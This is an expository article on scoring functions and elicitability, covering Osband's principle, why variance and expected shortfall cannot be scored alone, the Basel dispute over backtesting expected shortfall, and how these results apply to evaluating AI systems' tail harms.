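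For quantiles, this check works only if outcomes don't concentrate on one value. The coding agent's median harm is 0, but V averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 at x = 0. The expected penalty has a corner at 0, where its slope jumps from −0.5 to 0.4 without passing through zero. A penalty can still rank reports of this median, but an auditor who expects V to average zero would reject the correct report of 0.

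The economist Kent Osband worked in the other direction, from the identification function to the penalties, in his 1985 thesis on how to reward people for accurate cost forecasts. Suppose an outcome is a with probability p and b otherwise, and x is the true value of the metric. Then pV(x, a) + (1 − p)V(x, b) = 0. If S is a smooth consistent penalty, its slope S′ with respect to the report also averages zero at x, so pS′(x, a) + (1 − p)S′(x, b) = 0. Comparing the two equations shows that S′/V has the same value at a as at b. Repeating this for every pair of outcomes shows that the ratio depends on the report alone, so

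S′(x, y) = h(x) · V(x, y).

An evaluator can build a penalty by choosing a positive function h and integrating the product of h and V over the report x. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) confirms that any such h works for a single-number metric, as long as the average of V is positive for reports that are too high and negative for reports that are too low. When V = x − y, the result is Savage's formula, and h is the second derivative of φ.

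The function h sets how heavily to penalize an error at each reported value. For squared error, h is constant. For the log penalty, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 1,000 at a reported failure rate of 0.1% and about 41 at 2.5%. This difference is why the two penalties ranked the false reports of 0.1% and 2.5% differently.

### Why pooling rules out the variance

Osband also found that if an elicitable metric has the same value t for two outcome distributions, it must have the value t for every mixture of them. This means the metric's *level sets*, the sets of distributions that share a value, must be convex.

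The proof takes a few lines. Let S be a strictly consistent scoring function for the metric, and let t be the true value for both F and G. Draw each outcome from G with probability λ and from F otherwise. The expected penalty of any report x in this pool is

(1 − λ) · E_F[S(x, Y)] + λ · E_G[S(x, Y)].

Under F, the expected penalty is lower at t than at any other report, and the same is true under G. The weighted average of the two penalties, which is the expected penalty in the pool, is therefore also lowest at t. Because S is strictly consistent, the expected penalty in the pool is lowest at the pool's true value, so that value is t.

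Suppose one system always does harm of size 0 and another always does harm of size 1. Each has variance 0. Merging their logs in equal parts gives a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, since every outcome is 1/2 away from the mean. A scoring function that gives a report of 0 the best average score for each system separately must also give it the best average score on the merged logs, where 0 is wrong. Variance is therefore not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function always gives the true value the best average score.

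The same pair of systems rules out other measures of spread. The standard deviation is 0 for each system and 1/2 for the pool. If 60% of the pool comes from the harmless system, the median harm is 0 and the 0.9-quantile is 1, so the distance between them is 1, although it is 0 for each system alone. Expected shortfall fails the condition too, which led to a long dispute in finance.

The same pooling argument rules out identification functions. If V(t, Y) averages zero under both F and G, it averages zero under every pool of the two, so t must be the pool's value. This is why the variance has neither a scoring function nor an identification function of its own.

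The argument applies only if the pooled distributions are among those the evaluator considers possible. If each outcome is coded 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. A system that never fails and one that always fails, the pair in the counterexample, both have variance 0. But if the evaluator knows that the failure rate is at most 1/2, each variance corresponds to exactly one rate, so she can convert a reported variance into a failure rate and score that.

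Osband proved that any one-to-one transformation of an elicitable metric is also elicitable. An auditor can therefore score reports of several metrics that are hard or impossible to estimate without bias. The odds of failure, p/(1 − p), and the mean time to failure, 1/p, have no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of trials, but she can convert a reported value of either into a failure rate and score it with squared error. An unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one failure in five tries at a prompt requires at least five trials. She needs only one trial to score a reported chance x, because x corresponds to a failure rate of 1 − (1 − x)^(1/5). As with the unbiased estimate, all trials must use the same prompt.

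### When the pooling condition is enough

Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham took up Osband's unpublished work in 2008. They coined the term "elicitable" and studied outcomes with finitely many possible values. Gneiting still listed it as an open question whether a converse of Osband's condition holds for continuous outcomes.

Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, proved that, under two assumptions, the pooling condition guarantees both a scoring function and an identification function for a metric on the set of all distributions with a bounded density. The metric must be continuous, so that small changes in the distribution never make it jump, and it must always be possible to raise or lower the metric by slightly changing the distribution.

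The proof fixes a value t. By continuity and the pooling condition, pooling two distributions with values below t gives another with a value below t, and the same holds above t. The distributions with values below t and those with values above t therefore form two convex sets. A flat surface can separate them, much as a straight line can separate two convex shapes that do not overlap in the plane. This surface consists of the distributions under which some function of the outcome has an average of zero. That function is the identification function for t, and integrating these functions over t gives a penalty. Lambert had published a similar theorem in 2012, but Steinwart and colleagues found a gap at the integration step, because he had not shown that the functions for different values of t fit together well enough to integrate. Their own proof shows that a suitable function exists but does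 not give a way to find it.

Frongillo and Kash (2015) showed in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* that the condition is not sufficient without such assumptions. It can be insufficient even for metrics that take only finitely many values, according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025).

### Ratios of averages

Many safety metrics divide one average by another. Let r(Y) and s(Y) be two quantities that an auditor can compute from a single outcome, with s positive, and let the metric be T = E[r(Y)]/E[s(Y)]. The function V(x, y) = x·s(y) − r(y) has mean x·E[s(Y)] − E[r(Y)], which is zero only at x = T. Integrating 2V over the report gives the penalty

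S(x, y) = s(y)x² − 2r(y)x.

Completing the square shows that its mean is

E[s(Y)] · (x − T)² − E[r(Y)]²/E[s(Y)].

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is lowest at x = T. This calculation only requires the mean of s to be positive, so s can be zero for some outcomes. The penalty can be negative, but this doesn't matter because the auditor only compares totals. Gneiting gives the general family, which again has one member for each convex function.

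Suppose an agent causes one harm in every session, but completes four tasks in half of its sessions and one task in the other half. Its true ratio of harms to completed tasks is 1/2.5, or 0.4. If an auditor computes the ratio for each session and scores reports by their squared distance from it, the best report is the average of 0.25 and 1, which is 0.625. The auditor could instead give a report x the penalty sx² − 2rx, where r is the number of harms in a session and s is the number of completed tasks. This penalty is 4x² − 2x in four-task sessions and x² − 2x in one-task sessions. It averages −0.40 for a report of 0.4 and −0.27 for a report of 0.625, so the true ratio gets the lower penalty.

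*Precision* is the share of a filter's blocked messages that are harmful. Here s is 1 if the message is blocked and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 only if the message is both blocked and harmful. The penalty is zero for messages the filter lets through and, for blocked messages, equals squared error apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In the first section, pooling a filter with 90% precision and one with 10% gave a combined precision of 10.8%. This doesn't violate Osband's condition, which applies only when the pooled systems have the same value.

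Developers often combine precision with *recall*, the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the rate of harmful messages blocked, FP the rate of harmless messages blocked and FN the rate of harmful messages missed. F1 is also a ratio of averages. For a reported F1 score x, the penalty is 2x² − 4x for each harmful message blocked, x² for each harmless message blocked or harmful message missed, and zero for each harmless message let through. If a filter blocks 60 harmful messages and 20 harmless ones and misses 40 harmful ones, the total penalty is 180x² − 240x, which is lowest at x = 2/3, the F1 score in that sample.

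The ordinary average of precision and recall is not elicitable. For example, one filter might block 10 harmful messages out of every 1,000, miss 10 and never block a harmless one, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another might block 10 harmful and 10 harmless messages out of every 1,000 and miss nothing, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The average is 0.75 for each filter, but if equal numbers of messages from each are pooled, precision and recall are both 2/3, and the average falls to 2/3. The F1 score is 2/3 for each filter and for the pool.

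The mean divided by the standard deviation, which investors call the Sharpe ratio, also fails. A developer could use it to reward systems whose benefits are large and steady. Suppose one system's benefit is 0 or 2 and another's is 0 or 6, with equal probability in each case. The first has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean and standard deviation of 3, so both ratios are 1. Pooling the two systems equally gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, so the ratio drops to 0.82. The formula for ratios doesn't apply because the standard deviation is not the average of any quantity that can be computed from a single outcome.

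Ratios of averages can be scored but usually have no unbiased estimator, whereas the variance has an unbiased estimator but can't be scored. An unbiased estimator exists only if the metric of a pool is always a polynomial in the mixing proportion, even when the pooled systems have different values. A scoring function requires only that pooling two systems with the same value leaves that value unchanged. Suppose an auditor runs many audits of the agent with 0.4 harms per task, each covering two sessions. If she divides harms by tasks in each audit, she gets 0.25, 0.4 or 1, and these results average 0.51. If she instead adds up each possible report's penalties over the same sessions, the report with the lowest total approaches 0.4 as the number of audits grows.

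## 2011–2023: the dispute over backtesting expected shortfall

Expected shortfall has no scoring function of its own. This became a practical problem when banking regulators adopted the measure and wanted to *backtest* it, which means checking banks' earlier reports against the losses that followed. Critics said this was impossible. The dispute lasted several years, and its results apply equally to AI evaluations that average the worst cases.

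### Value at risk and expected shortfall

*Value at risk* (VaR) at tail level τ is the τ-quantile of harm, and *expected shortfall* (ES) is the average harm in the worst 1 − τ of cases. With τ = 0.9, 90% of sessions do no more harm than the VaR, and the ES is the mean harm in the worst 10%. If sessions tie at the cutoff, ES includes only enough of them to make up that share. The coding agent that does harm of size 10 in a tenth of its sessions has an ES of 10 at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.8 its ES is 5, because half of the worst fifth of its sessions are harmless.

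Like any quantile, VaR ignores how bad the worst cases are. It can also penalise diversification. Suppose a bank can lend all its money to one borrower, whose default has a probability of 8% and costs the bank 10, or split the money equally between two such borrowers whose defaults are independent. At τ = 0.9, the VaR of the single loan is 0, because the chance of default is below 10%. Splitting the money raises the VaR to 5, because the chance of at least one default is about 15%, but lowers the ES from 8 to 5.3.

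Unlike VaR, ES is *coherent*, which is risk theorists' term for a measure that never penalises diversification in this way and meets a few other basic conditions, such as doubling when every loss doubles.

### Why expected shortfall has no scoring function

Consider two systems with the same ES at τ = 0.9, and an even pool of their outcomes.

| | Harm 0 | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
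| System A | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| System B | 90% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 2 |
| Even pool | 85% | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.25 |

The worst 10% of A's sessions all do harm of size 2. The worst 10% of B's sessions are split equally between harm of size 1 and size 3, so they also average 2. In the pool, a quarter of the worst 10% do harm of size 3 and the rest do harm of size 2, so the average rises to 2.25. B's sessions with harm 1 drop out of the worst 10% because A has enough sessions with harm 2 to replace them. ES is therefore not elicitable, because pooling two systems with the same value of an elicitable metric must preserve that value.

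A formula due to Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev shows where the extra 0.25 comes from. Write (y − z)₊ for the amount by which y exceeds z, or zero if it does not. Then

ES = min over z of z + E[(Y − z)₊]/(1 − τ).

To see why, raise z by a small amount ε. The first term rises by ε, and the second falls by ε·P(Y > z)/(1 − τ). These changes cancel when P(Y > z) = 1 − τ, so the best z is the VaR. At the VaR, the second term is the average excess over the VaR in the worst 1 − τ share of cases, and adding the VaR gives the ES. The formula also holds when several outcomes are tied at the threshold.

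For system A, the expression equals 4 − z up to z = 2, then rises, so its minimum is 2 at z = 2. For system B, it equals 2 for any z between 0 and 1, all of which are 0.9-quantiles, but 2.5 at z = 2. No single z is best for both systems, and the pooled expression must use one threshold for all sessions. Its minimum is at z = 2, where the average of 2 and 2.5 is 2.25. If the two systems had shared a VaR as well as an ES, pooling would have changed neither. This suggests fixing the problem by asking for both VaR and ES.

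### From a theorem to a regulatory dispute

Weber had proved in 2006 that ES is not elicitable, and Gneiting's 2011 paper on point forecasts made the result widely known. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, decided to replace VaR with ES in the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. In *General properties of backtestable statistics*, Acerbi and Szekely (2017) attribute part of the controversy that followed to the lack of a formal definition of a backtestable metric, which left the connection between backtesting and elicitability unclear.

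Prominent quantitative analysts had warned against ES on the grounds that no backtest for it existed. *Backtesting expected shortfall*, a later comment article on Risk magazine's website, repeats the argument that no rigorous backtest of ES can exist, because a rigorous backtest requires an elicitable measure and Gneiting proved that ES is not elicitable. The dispute is over whether a backtest requires elicitability.

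The International Association of Insurance Supervisors consulted on its own capital standard in December 2014 and eventually chose VaR. According to Acerbi and Szekely, one reason was that ES had no backtest.

In the same month, Acerbi and Szekely published backtests for ES in Risk. One of them asks the bank to report a VaR, z, as well as an ES, r, and averages

r − y·1{y > z}/(1 − τ),

where 1{y > z} is 1 if the loss y exceeds z and 0 otherwise. If losses are continuous and both reports are true, this average should be close to zero. They also pointed out that elicitability has no bearing on whether a single model is right. But their tests took the reported VaR as given, and if it was wrong the results could mislead in either direction.

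Others proposed replacing ES with expectiles, the asymmetric averages described in the previous section. Johanna Ziegel had proved that expectiles with a weight w of at least one half are the only risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable. But expectiles can rank systems differently from ES. With w = 0.9, the expectile is 1.38 for system A and 1 for system B, although both systems have the same average harm in their worst 10% of sessions.

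### Basel's compromise

The Basel Committee used ES to set capital and VaR to check the models. The capital chapter of its *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate ES at τ = 0.975, calibrated to a period of market stress. The backtesting chapter requires them to compare each day's loss with VaR at τ = 0.99. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. An accurate model has an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days.

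| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier used in the capital calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model. Each trading desk faces a further test at both τ = 0.975 and τ = 0.99, and a desk with too many exceptions must use a standard formula instead of its own model.

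These counts are easy to collect but give weak evidence. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model lands in the amber zone or worse about 11% of the time. A model whose losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The counts also don't measure how large the losses beyond the VaR are, and this gap was a reason for adopting ES. For normally distributed losses with mean zero, a VaR at τ = 0.99 and an ES at τ = 0.975 are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. If the real tail is much heavier than the bank's model implies, the ES can be far too low even when the VaR is right.

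The official start date for the Committee's rules was 1 January 2023, but countries apply them through their own laws, and many have delayed. Canada and Japan had introduced the new market-risk standards by mid-2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The European Union had postponed them twice, to 1 January 2027, and in June 2026 the Commission adopted relief measures lasting until the end of 2029. These would take effect unless member states or the European Parliament vetoed them within six months, according to Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026). The United Kingdom plans to apply the rules for internal models from 2028.

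The United States published a new proposal in March 2026, which the Commission said departed from the international standards. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its capital rules, and Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) gave the date of the vote as 10 December. There is still little practical experience of using ES for capital and VaR for backtesting, because few banks anywhere have adopted internal models under the new standards.

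### Ranking two models and refuting one

Part of the dispute came from confusing the task of ranking rival reports with that of testing a single model. To rank reports, a regulator needs a penalty that is lowest on average for the true report, so elicitability matters. To test a model, she can check whether the real outcomes would be too unlikely if the model were right. If a bank supplies its whole predicted distribution of losses for each day, she can simulate thousands of years from these distributions and calculate any test statistic for each year. She rejects the model if the real year's statistic is more extreme than almost all the simulated ones.

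A scoring function can mislead an auditor who uses it to refute a prediction. Suppose a developer predicts that an agent will do harm of size 10 in a tenth of its sessions and no harm in the rest. The predicted mean is 1, and its expected squared error is 9. If the agent then does harm of size 2 in every session, the true mean is twice the predicted one, but the squared error of the prediction is only 1, far below the expected 9. Squared error can still rank a predicted mean of 2 above a predicted mean of 1, because both are scored on the same outcomes.

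Refutation also can't show which of two correct forecasters is better informed. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) simulated returns whose mean changes every day. One forecaster knows each day's mean and predicts a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of 1. The other doesn't know it and always predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Both are right given what they know. At τ = 0.975, the informed forecaster's ES varies from day to day around 2.34, while the uninformed forecaster always reports 3.31.

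Fissler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated samples of 250 days. When the bank had the informed model, traditional backtests put it in the green zone in 89% to 94% of samples, and comparisons with the uninformed method did so in 87% to 88%. When the bank had the uninformed model, the traditional tests tended to accept it even though a better method was available. A traditional backtest checks a forecast only against the information used to make it, so it can't detect that another forecaster has more information.

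They therefore proposed that regulators use a scoring function to compare each bank's model with a standard method. The regulator divides the difference between the two models' average penalties by an estimate of its standard error. A bank's model is green if it does significantly better than the standard method, red if it does significantly worse, and amber otherwise. If the regulator accepts only green models, the bank has to show that its model is better, whereas under a traditional backtest the regulator has to show that the model is wrong. A comparative test would suit an AI regulator who has a simple baseline, such as the previous model's failure rate. It can't show that the winning forecast is accurate, because both forecasts may be poor.

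### What a backtest can reveal

In their 2017 paper, Acerbi and Szekely proposed a formal definition of backtestability. A metric is *backtestable* if there is a function Z(r, y) of the report and the outcome whose expected value

- is zero exactly when r is the true value, and
- rises strictly as r rises.

This is an identification function with an added condition, which guarantees that if two reports err in the same direction, the average of Z is further from zero for the worse one. For the mean, Z = r − y is such a function.

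Integrating Z over r produces a scoring function, so every backtestable metric is elicitable. ES and the variance are not elicitable, so they are not backtestable. The critics were right under this definition, which allows the test to use only the reported ES and the outcomes.

Acerbi and Szekely's definition also narrows the choice of test, because it requires that Z never fall as r rises, whatever the outcome y. As in the previous section, multiplying an identification function by any positive function h(r) gives another valid one. For the mean, the product is h(r)(r − y), whose slope in r is h′(r)(r − y) + h(r). If h′(r) is not zero, an extreme enough y makes this slope negative, so h must be constant. The only backtest of the mean is therefore r − y, apart from a constant factor, and they proved the same kind of result for quantiles.

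A metric can meet this definition even if a backtest cannot show how large an error is. Suppose a developer claims that 90% of sessions need at most 50 hours of repair, but in the long run 16% need more. If 6% need between 50 and 51 hours and the other 10% need more than 51, the true 0.9-quantile is 51 hours. If all 16% need more than 5,000 hours, the true quantile is above 5,000. The exception rate is 16% in both cases, so even an auditor who knows it exactly can learn from it only whether the reported quantile is too low or too high.

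Acerbi and Szekely call a backtest *sharp* if its expected value determines the true value of the metric. The backtest for the mean is sharp, because the average of r − y is the size of the error. The quantile backtest is not, so Basel's coloured zones can't measure how wrong a VaR is. A tiny error can put a bank in the red zone if many losses lie just beyond the reported VaR. A bank can also stay in the green zone when the true quantile is far beyond the reported VaR, as long as the exception rate is only slightly too high.

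Expectiles fall between these two cases. With w = 0.9, the expected value of the identification function rises by between 0.1 and 0.9 for each unit added to the report. So if the function's average is −0.9, the true expectile is at least 1 and less than 9 above the report. This range widens as w approaches 1, and a regulator concerned with extreme losses would want w close to 1. This weakens the case for expectiles as an easily checked substitute for ES.

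### A test that errs towards alarm

Acerbi and Szekely's repair uses the minimisation formula directly. The developer reports both a VaR, z, and an ES, r, and the auditor averages

r − z − (y − z)₊/(1 − τ).

The expected value is r minus the true ES if z is the true VaR, and lower if z is wrong, because the expression that the formula minimises is then above its minimum. Acerbi and Szekely call this a *ridge backtest*, because the ground falls on both sides of a mountain ridge.

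Suppose a developer reports z = 0.5 and r = 1.5 for system B, whose true ES is 2. The reported VaR is acceptable because any value between 0 and 1 is a 0.9-quantile. The expected value of the test is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. In 95% of samples of 1,000 sessions, the average will lie within about 0.34 of this value, so the auditor can usually reject the report.

If the developer instead reports the correct ES of 2 but a VaR of 2, system B appears to have an ES of 2.5. The test may then reject the pair, which is a false alarm about the ES but not about the whole report, because the VaR is wrong. No reported VaR can make the ES look smaller than it is, so a developer can't hide an understated ES by changing the VaR.

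The 2014 test lacks this protection. If the developer reports z = 2 and r = 1.5 for system B, the test counts only the sessions with harm 3. They contribute 0.05 × 3/0.1 = 1.5, which equals the reported r, so the test's expected value is zero and the understated ES passes. The ridge test has an expected value of −1 for the same report.

The ridge test is also less sensitive than the 2014 test to small errors in the VaR. Suppose harm follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and τ = 0.95. The true VaR is 1.64 and the true ES is 2.06. An error of 0.1 in the reported VaR shifts the expected value of the ridge test by 0.01, compared with more than 0.3 for the 2014 test. The shift is small because the true VaR is at the minimum of a smooth curve, where the curve is nearly flat. If many sessions have harm exactly equal to the VaR, as in system A, the curve has a corner there and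 the shift is proportional to the error.

The same mechanism explains why analysts had backtested variances for decades without apparent difficulty. The variance is the minimum over m of E[(Y − m)²], so analysts can check a reported variance v and mean m with v − (y − m)². Again, a wrong m can only make the risk look larger. For the coding agent, whose harm has mean 1 and variance 9, using m = 0 makes the variance look like 10.

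This protection does not rule out an overstated ES. If a developer reports z = 2 and r = 2.5 for system B, the expected value is zero even though r overstates the ES by 0.5. An average near zero is therefore evidence that the true ES is no higher than the report, but it doesn't show that the report is exact. A regulator worried about understated risk may accept this, but a company deciding whether it still needs an expensive safeguard might not, because it also loses money when a report is too high.

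Judging whether the ridge test's average is too far from zero to be chance also takes more information than testing a VaR forecast. If a VaR forecast is right and outcomes are independent, the number of exceptions always follows the same binomial distribution, so the auditor needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. The spread of the ridge test's average depends on the shape of the tail. With 1,000 sessions from one stable system, an auditor can often estimate that spread from the data. A bank's 250 trading days contain only about six losses beyond the VaR at τ = 0.975, and its forecasts change daily. Acerbi and Szekely therefore simulate from the bank's full predicted distributions, which the bank has to store. *Backtesting expected shortfall* mentions positive feedback from the Bank of Italy's risk team after early trials of their approach. Auditors who want to stop as soon as they have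 enough evidence need the sequential tests developed from 2022.

### Scoring the two numbers together

The ridge test can refute a report, but it doesn't rank rivals. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2015 that VaR and ES are *jointly elicitable*, meaning that some penalty for the pair is lowest on average only when both numbers are true. Acerbi and Szekely had proposed such a penalty in 2014, but it required ES to stay within a fixed multiple of VaR and lacked a formal proof. Fissler and colleagues give a whole family that needs no such restriction. For a positive ES, one member of the family is

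S(z, r, y) = [z + (y − z)₊/(1 − τ)]/r + log r.

The score's consistency follows from the minimisation formula. For any positive r, the expected value of the bracket is lowest when z is the VaR, and that lowest value is the ES. Setting z to the VaR leaves ES/r + log r, whose slope in r is (r − ES)/r². The slope is negative when r is below the ES and positive when r is above it, so the expected score is lowest at r = ES.

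The table shows the expected penalties for four reports about system B at τ = 0.9, using natural logarithms.

| Reported VaR | Reported ES | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 2 (true) | 1.69 |
| 0.5 (true) | 1.5 (false) | 1.74 |
| 2 (false) | 2.5 (false) | 1.92 |
| 2 (false) | 2 (true) | 1.94 |

The report in which both numbers are true has the lowest penalty, but the one with a true ES and a false VaR has the highest, above even the one in which both are false. When z is fixed at 2, the penalty is lowest at r = 2.5, because that is the average value of the bracket. The score therefore ranks pairs of VaR and ES, and an evaluator can't use it to decide which of two developers has the better ES if their VaRs differ. This limitation arises because ES has no score of its own and has to be scored together with VaR.

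The evaluator can add up penalties across daily forecasts or model versions, as with any other scoring function. Measuring harm in minutes instead of hours adds the same constant to every penalty, so the ranking doesn't change. Other penalties in the family can rank two false pairs differently, so the evaluator should choose the penalty before seeing the outcomes.

### Expected shortfall for language models

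In *SHARP* (January 2026), Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson applied ES to language models under the name CVaR. They gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and collected one answer per prompt from each. Three language models scored every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The team combined these scores into a value h between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm, then added up −log(1 − h) over the four kinds to get the answer's "log-risk". A model's CVaR at τ = 0.95 is the average log-risk of its worst 5% of answers (about 45).

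The CVaR ranged from 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.4 for Llama 3.1 405B. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty and could distinguish 80% of model pairs at the 95% level. They recommend sorting models into tiers instead of relying on a full ranking.

ES's lack of a scoring function does not undermine this comparison, because the team estimated each model's CVaR directly from hundreds of answers and compared the estimates. Such an estimate converges to the true value as the number of prompts grows, provided that the average log-risk is finite and the prompts are a random sample of those the metric is meant to cover. It is biased downward, because it uses the threshold that minimises the formula in that particular sample. With only 10 sessions from system B, for example, the estimate at τ = 0.9 is the largest harm observed, which averages 1.45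 instead of the true value of 2.

The results support the case for a tail metric less strongly than Abhishek and colleagues suggest. They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk. In their summary of the 11 models, however, any two whose CVaRs differ by a factor of two also differ by a factor of at least 2.8 in mean log-risk. Ranking the models by the mean instead of CVaR would swap only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means are almost equal. A tail average can reveal dangers that the mean hides, such as an agent's rare but catastrophic failures, but on these prompts it adds little to the ranking.

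The choice of scale can also change how models rank by CVaR. Abhishek and colleagues treat log-risk as meaningful mainly for ordering answers, but CVaR is an average, so it depends on the distances between scores too. They also calculated CVaR for a version of the combined score that runs from 0 to 1 and keeps each model's answers in the same order. Qwen3-235B has a slightly higher CVaR than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the log scale (3.895 against 3.868) but a slightly lower one on the 0-to-1 scale (0.967 against 0.971). The differences are small, but more data would not settle which scale is right. Changing the scale can't reverse a ranking by VaR if VaR is defined as one particular score in the ordered list, because the same rule converts every model's scores and preserves their order.

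Backtesting theory becomes relevant when a developer publishes a CVaR as a forecast of how a model will behave on new prompts. SHARP's summary gives each model's CVaR and mean log-risk but not its VaR. An auditor with enough new answers from the same model could estimate the CVaR again and compare. With only a few answers from each of many model versions, she would also need the VaR, either to run the ridge test or to add up joint scores. She could pick her own threshold for the ridge test, but a wrong threshold could cause an alarm, so the developer could reasonably blame her choice. Publishing the VaR would take the developer almost no extra work, because anyone who calculates a CVaR has already found where the worst 5% begins.

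## 2015–2019: what extra reports and observations can repair, and what they cannot

Evaluators can score expected shortfall if developers report the VaR with it. The same approach works for the variance, which has no scoring function of its own either. If a developer reports a mean m and a variance v, the auditor can give each outcome y the penalty

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)².

The first term is lowest on average when m is the true mean, and the second when v + m² equals the true average of y². Since the variance is the average of y² minus the square of the mean, the total is lowest on average only when m and v are the true mean and variance. For the coding agent that does harm of size 10 in a tenth of its sessions, the average of y² is 10, so the best report is a mean of 1 and a variance of 9.

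### How many numbers a metric needs

In 2008, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham proposed counting the extra reports a metric needs. A metric's *elicitation complexity* is the smallest number of values a developer must report so that an evaluator can score them together and calculate the metric from them. The mean has complexity 1, and the variance and expected shortfall have complexity 2.

A metric can fail the pooling condition and still have complexity 1, as the square of the mean does. Suppose one system's outcome is always −1 and another's is always 1. The square of the mean is 1 for each system but 0 for an even pool, so it has no scoring function. But the developer can report the mean, and the evaluator can score that report and then square it. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, proved that the variance cannot be obtained this way from any single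 reported number. They count only reports that have an identification function. Otherwise a developer could encode a whole distribution in the infinitely many decimal places of one real number, and every metric would have complexity 1.

Some simple metrics have high complexity. Suppose an assistant can give six different answers to a question, and a developer wants to report the chance that two separate answers agree. This chance is the sum of the squared probabilities of the six answers. An evaluator who scores one answer at a time needs five reported numbers, as many as it takes to describe the whole distribution.

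### Scoring several outcomes together

The chance of agreement is easy to score if the evaluator looks at two answers at once, because she can see whether they agree. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, studied penalties of this kind, which depend on several independent outcomes from the same distribution. For a reported variance v and two outcomes, they use

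(v − (y₁ − y₂)²/2)².

This penalty is the squared error between v and the unbiased estimate of the variance from two outcomes. For the coding agent, that estimate is 50 in 18% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so the expected penalty is 0.18(50 − v)² + 0.82v², which is lowest at v = 9.

Osband's pooling argument doesn't rule out this penalty. In his counterexample, one system always causes harm of 0 and the other always causes harm of 1. If the auditor draws two outcomes from an even pool of the two systems, half of the pairs contain one outcome from each. Such pairs never occur when she tests the systems separately, so the expected penalty for the pool is not an average of the expected penalties for the two systems. The best report for the pool is its true variance.

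The method works for any metric with an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of outcomes, and for ratios of two such metrics. The square of the Sharpe ratio is one example, because the product of two independent outcomes, y₁y₂, is an unbiased estimate of the squared mean. Evaluators can also ask for fewer reports if they use more outcomes per penalty. For the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, four reports are enough with one outcome per penalty, three with two outcomes, and one with four. The method does not help with expected shortfall, which has no unbiased estimate from a fixed number of outcomes.

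An AI tester can often get the repeats she needs by sending the same prompt to a model many times, in separate sessions with the same settings. The answers are then independent draws from one distribution. If the metric describes a whole month's traffic, and the system and its use stay the same, any two randomly chosen sessions count as repeats. But she can't repeat an event that happens once, such as an agent's transfer of a hospital's records to a new database. She could run the transfer several times in a simulation, but the outcomes would come from the simulation's distribution.

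Banks face this problem because they cannot observe two independent losses for the same date. In *Multi-Observation Regression*, Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues (2018) suggest using losses from nearby days, assuming that the distribution changes gradually. Any change in the mean then inflates the estimated variance. If the mean loss rises from 1 to 3 between two days, half the squared difference between the two days' losses overstates the average variance by 2, on average. Close matches also become scarce when cases differ in many features, as requests to a chatbot do.

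### Metrics that no finite number of reports can repair

The worst possible severity is the lowest level that harm never exceeds. If one system's worst harm is 1 and another's is 100, any pool of the two has a worst harm of 100, however small the second system's share. The pool's value is always the larger of the two systems' values. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb call a metric with this property a *max-functional*.

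The *extreme value index*, γ, is also a max-functional for heavy-tailed harm. For large x, the chance of harm above x is roughly proportional to x^(−1/γ), so the chance falls more slowly when γ is larger. Doubling x divides it by about 4 if γ is 1/2 and by about 8 if γ is 1/3. In a pool of two such systems, almost all of the most extreme outcomes come from the system with γ = 1/2, so the pool's index is 1/2, the larger of the two.

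Max-functionals pass the pooling condition, because two systems with the same value keep it when pooled. They still have no scoring function. Suppose system A has a worst harm of 1 and system B a worst harm of 100. A strictly consistent penalty must favour a report of 1 for A and a report of 100 for B. Say that the report of 1 is better by 5 points on average for A, and the report of 100 is better by 500 points for B. In a pool with a share ε from B, the report of 1 leads by

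5(1 − ε) − 500ε,

which is positive when ε is below about 1%. The false report of 1 therefore beats the true report of 100 in every such pool. A different penalty would move the 1% limit, but could not bring it down to zero.

Scoring several outcomes together doesn't solve this. The false report's lead then becomes a polynomial in ε, but it is still positive at ε = 0, so it stays positive for small enough ε.

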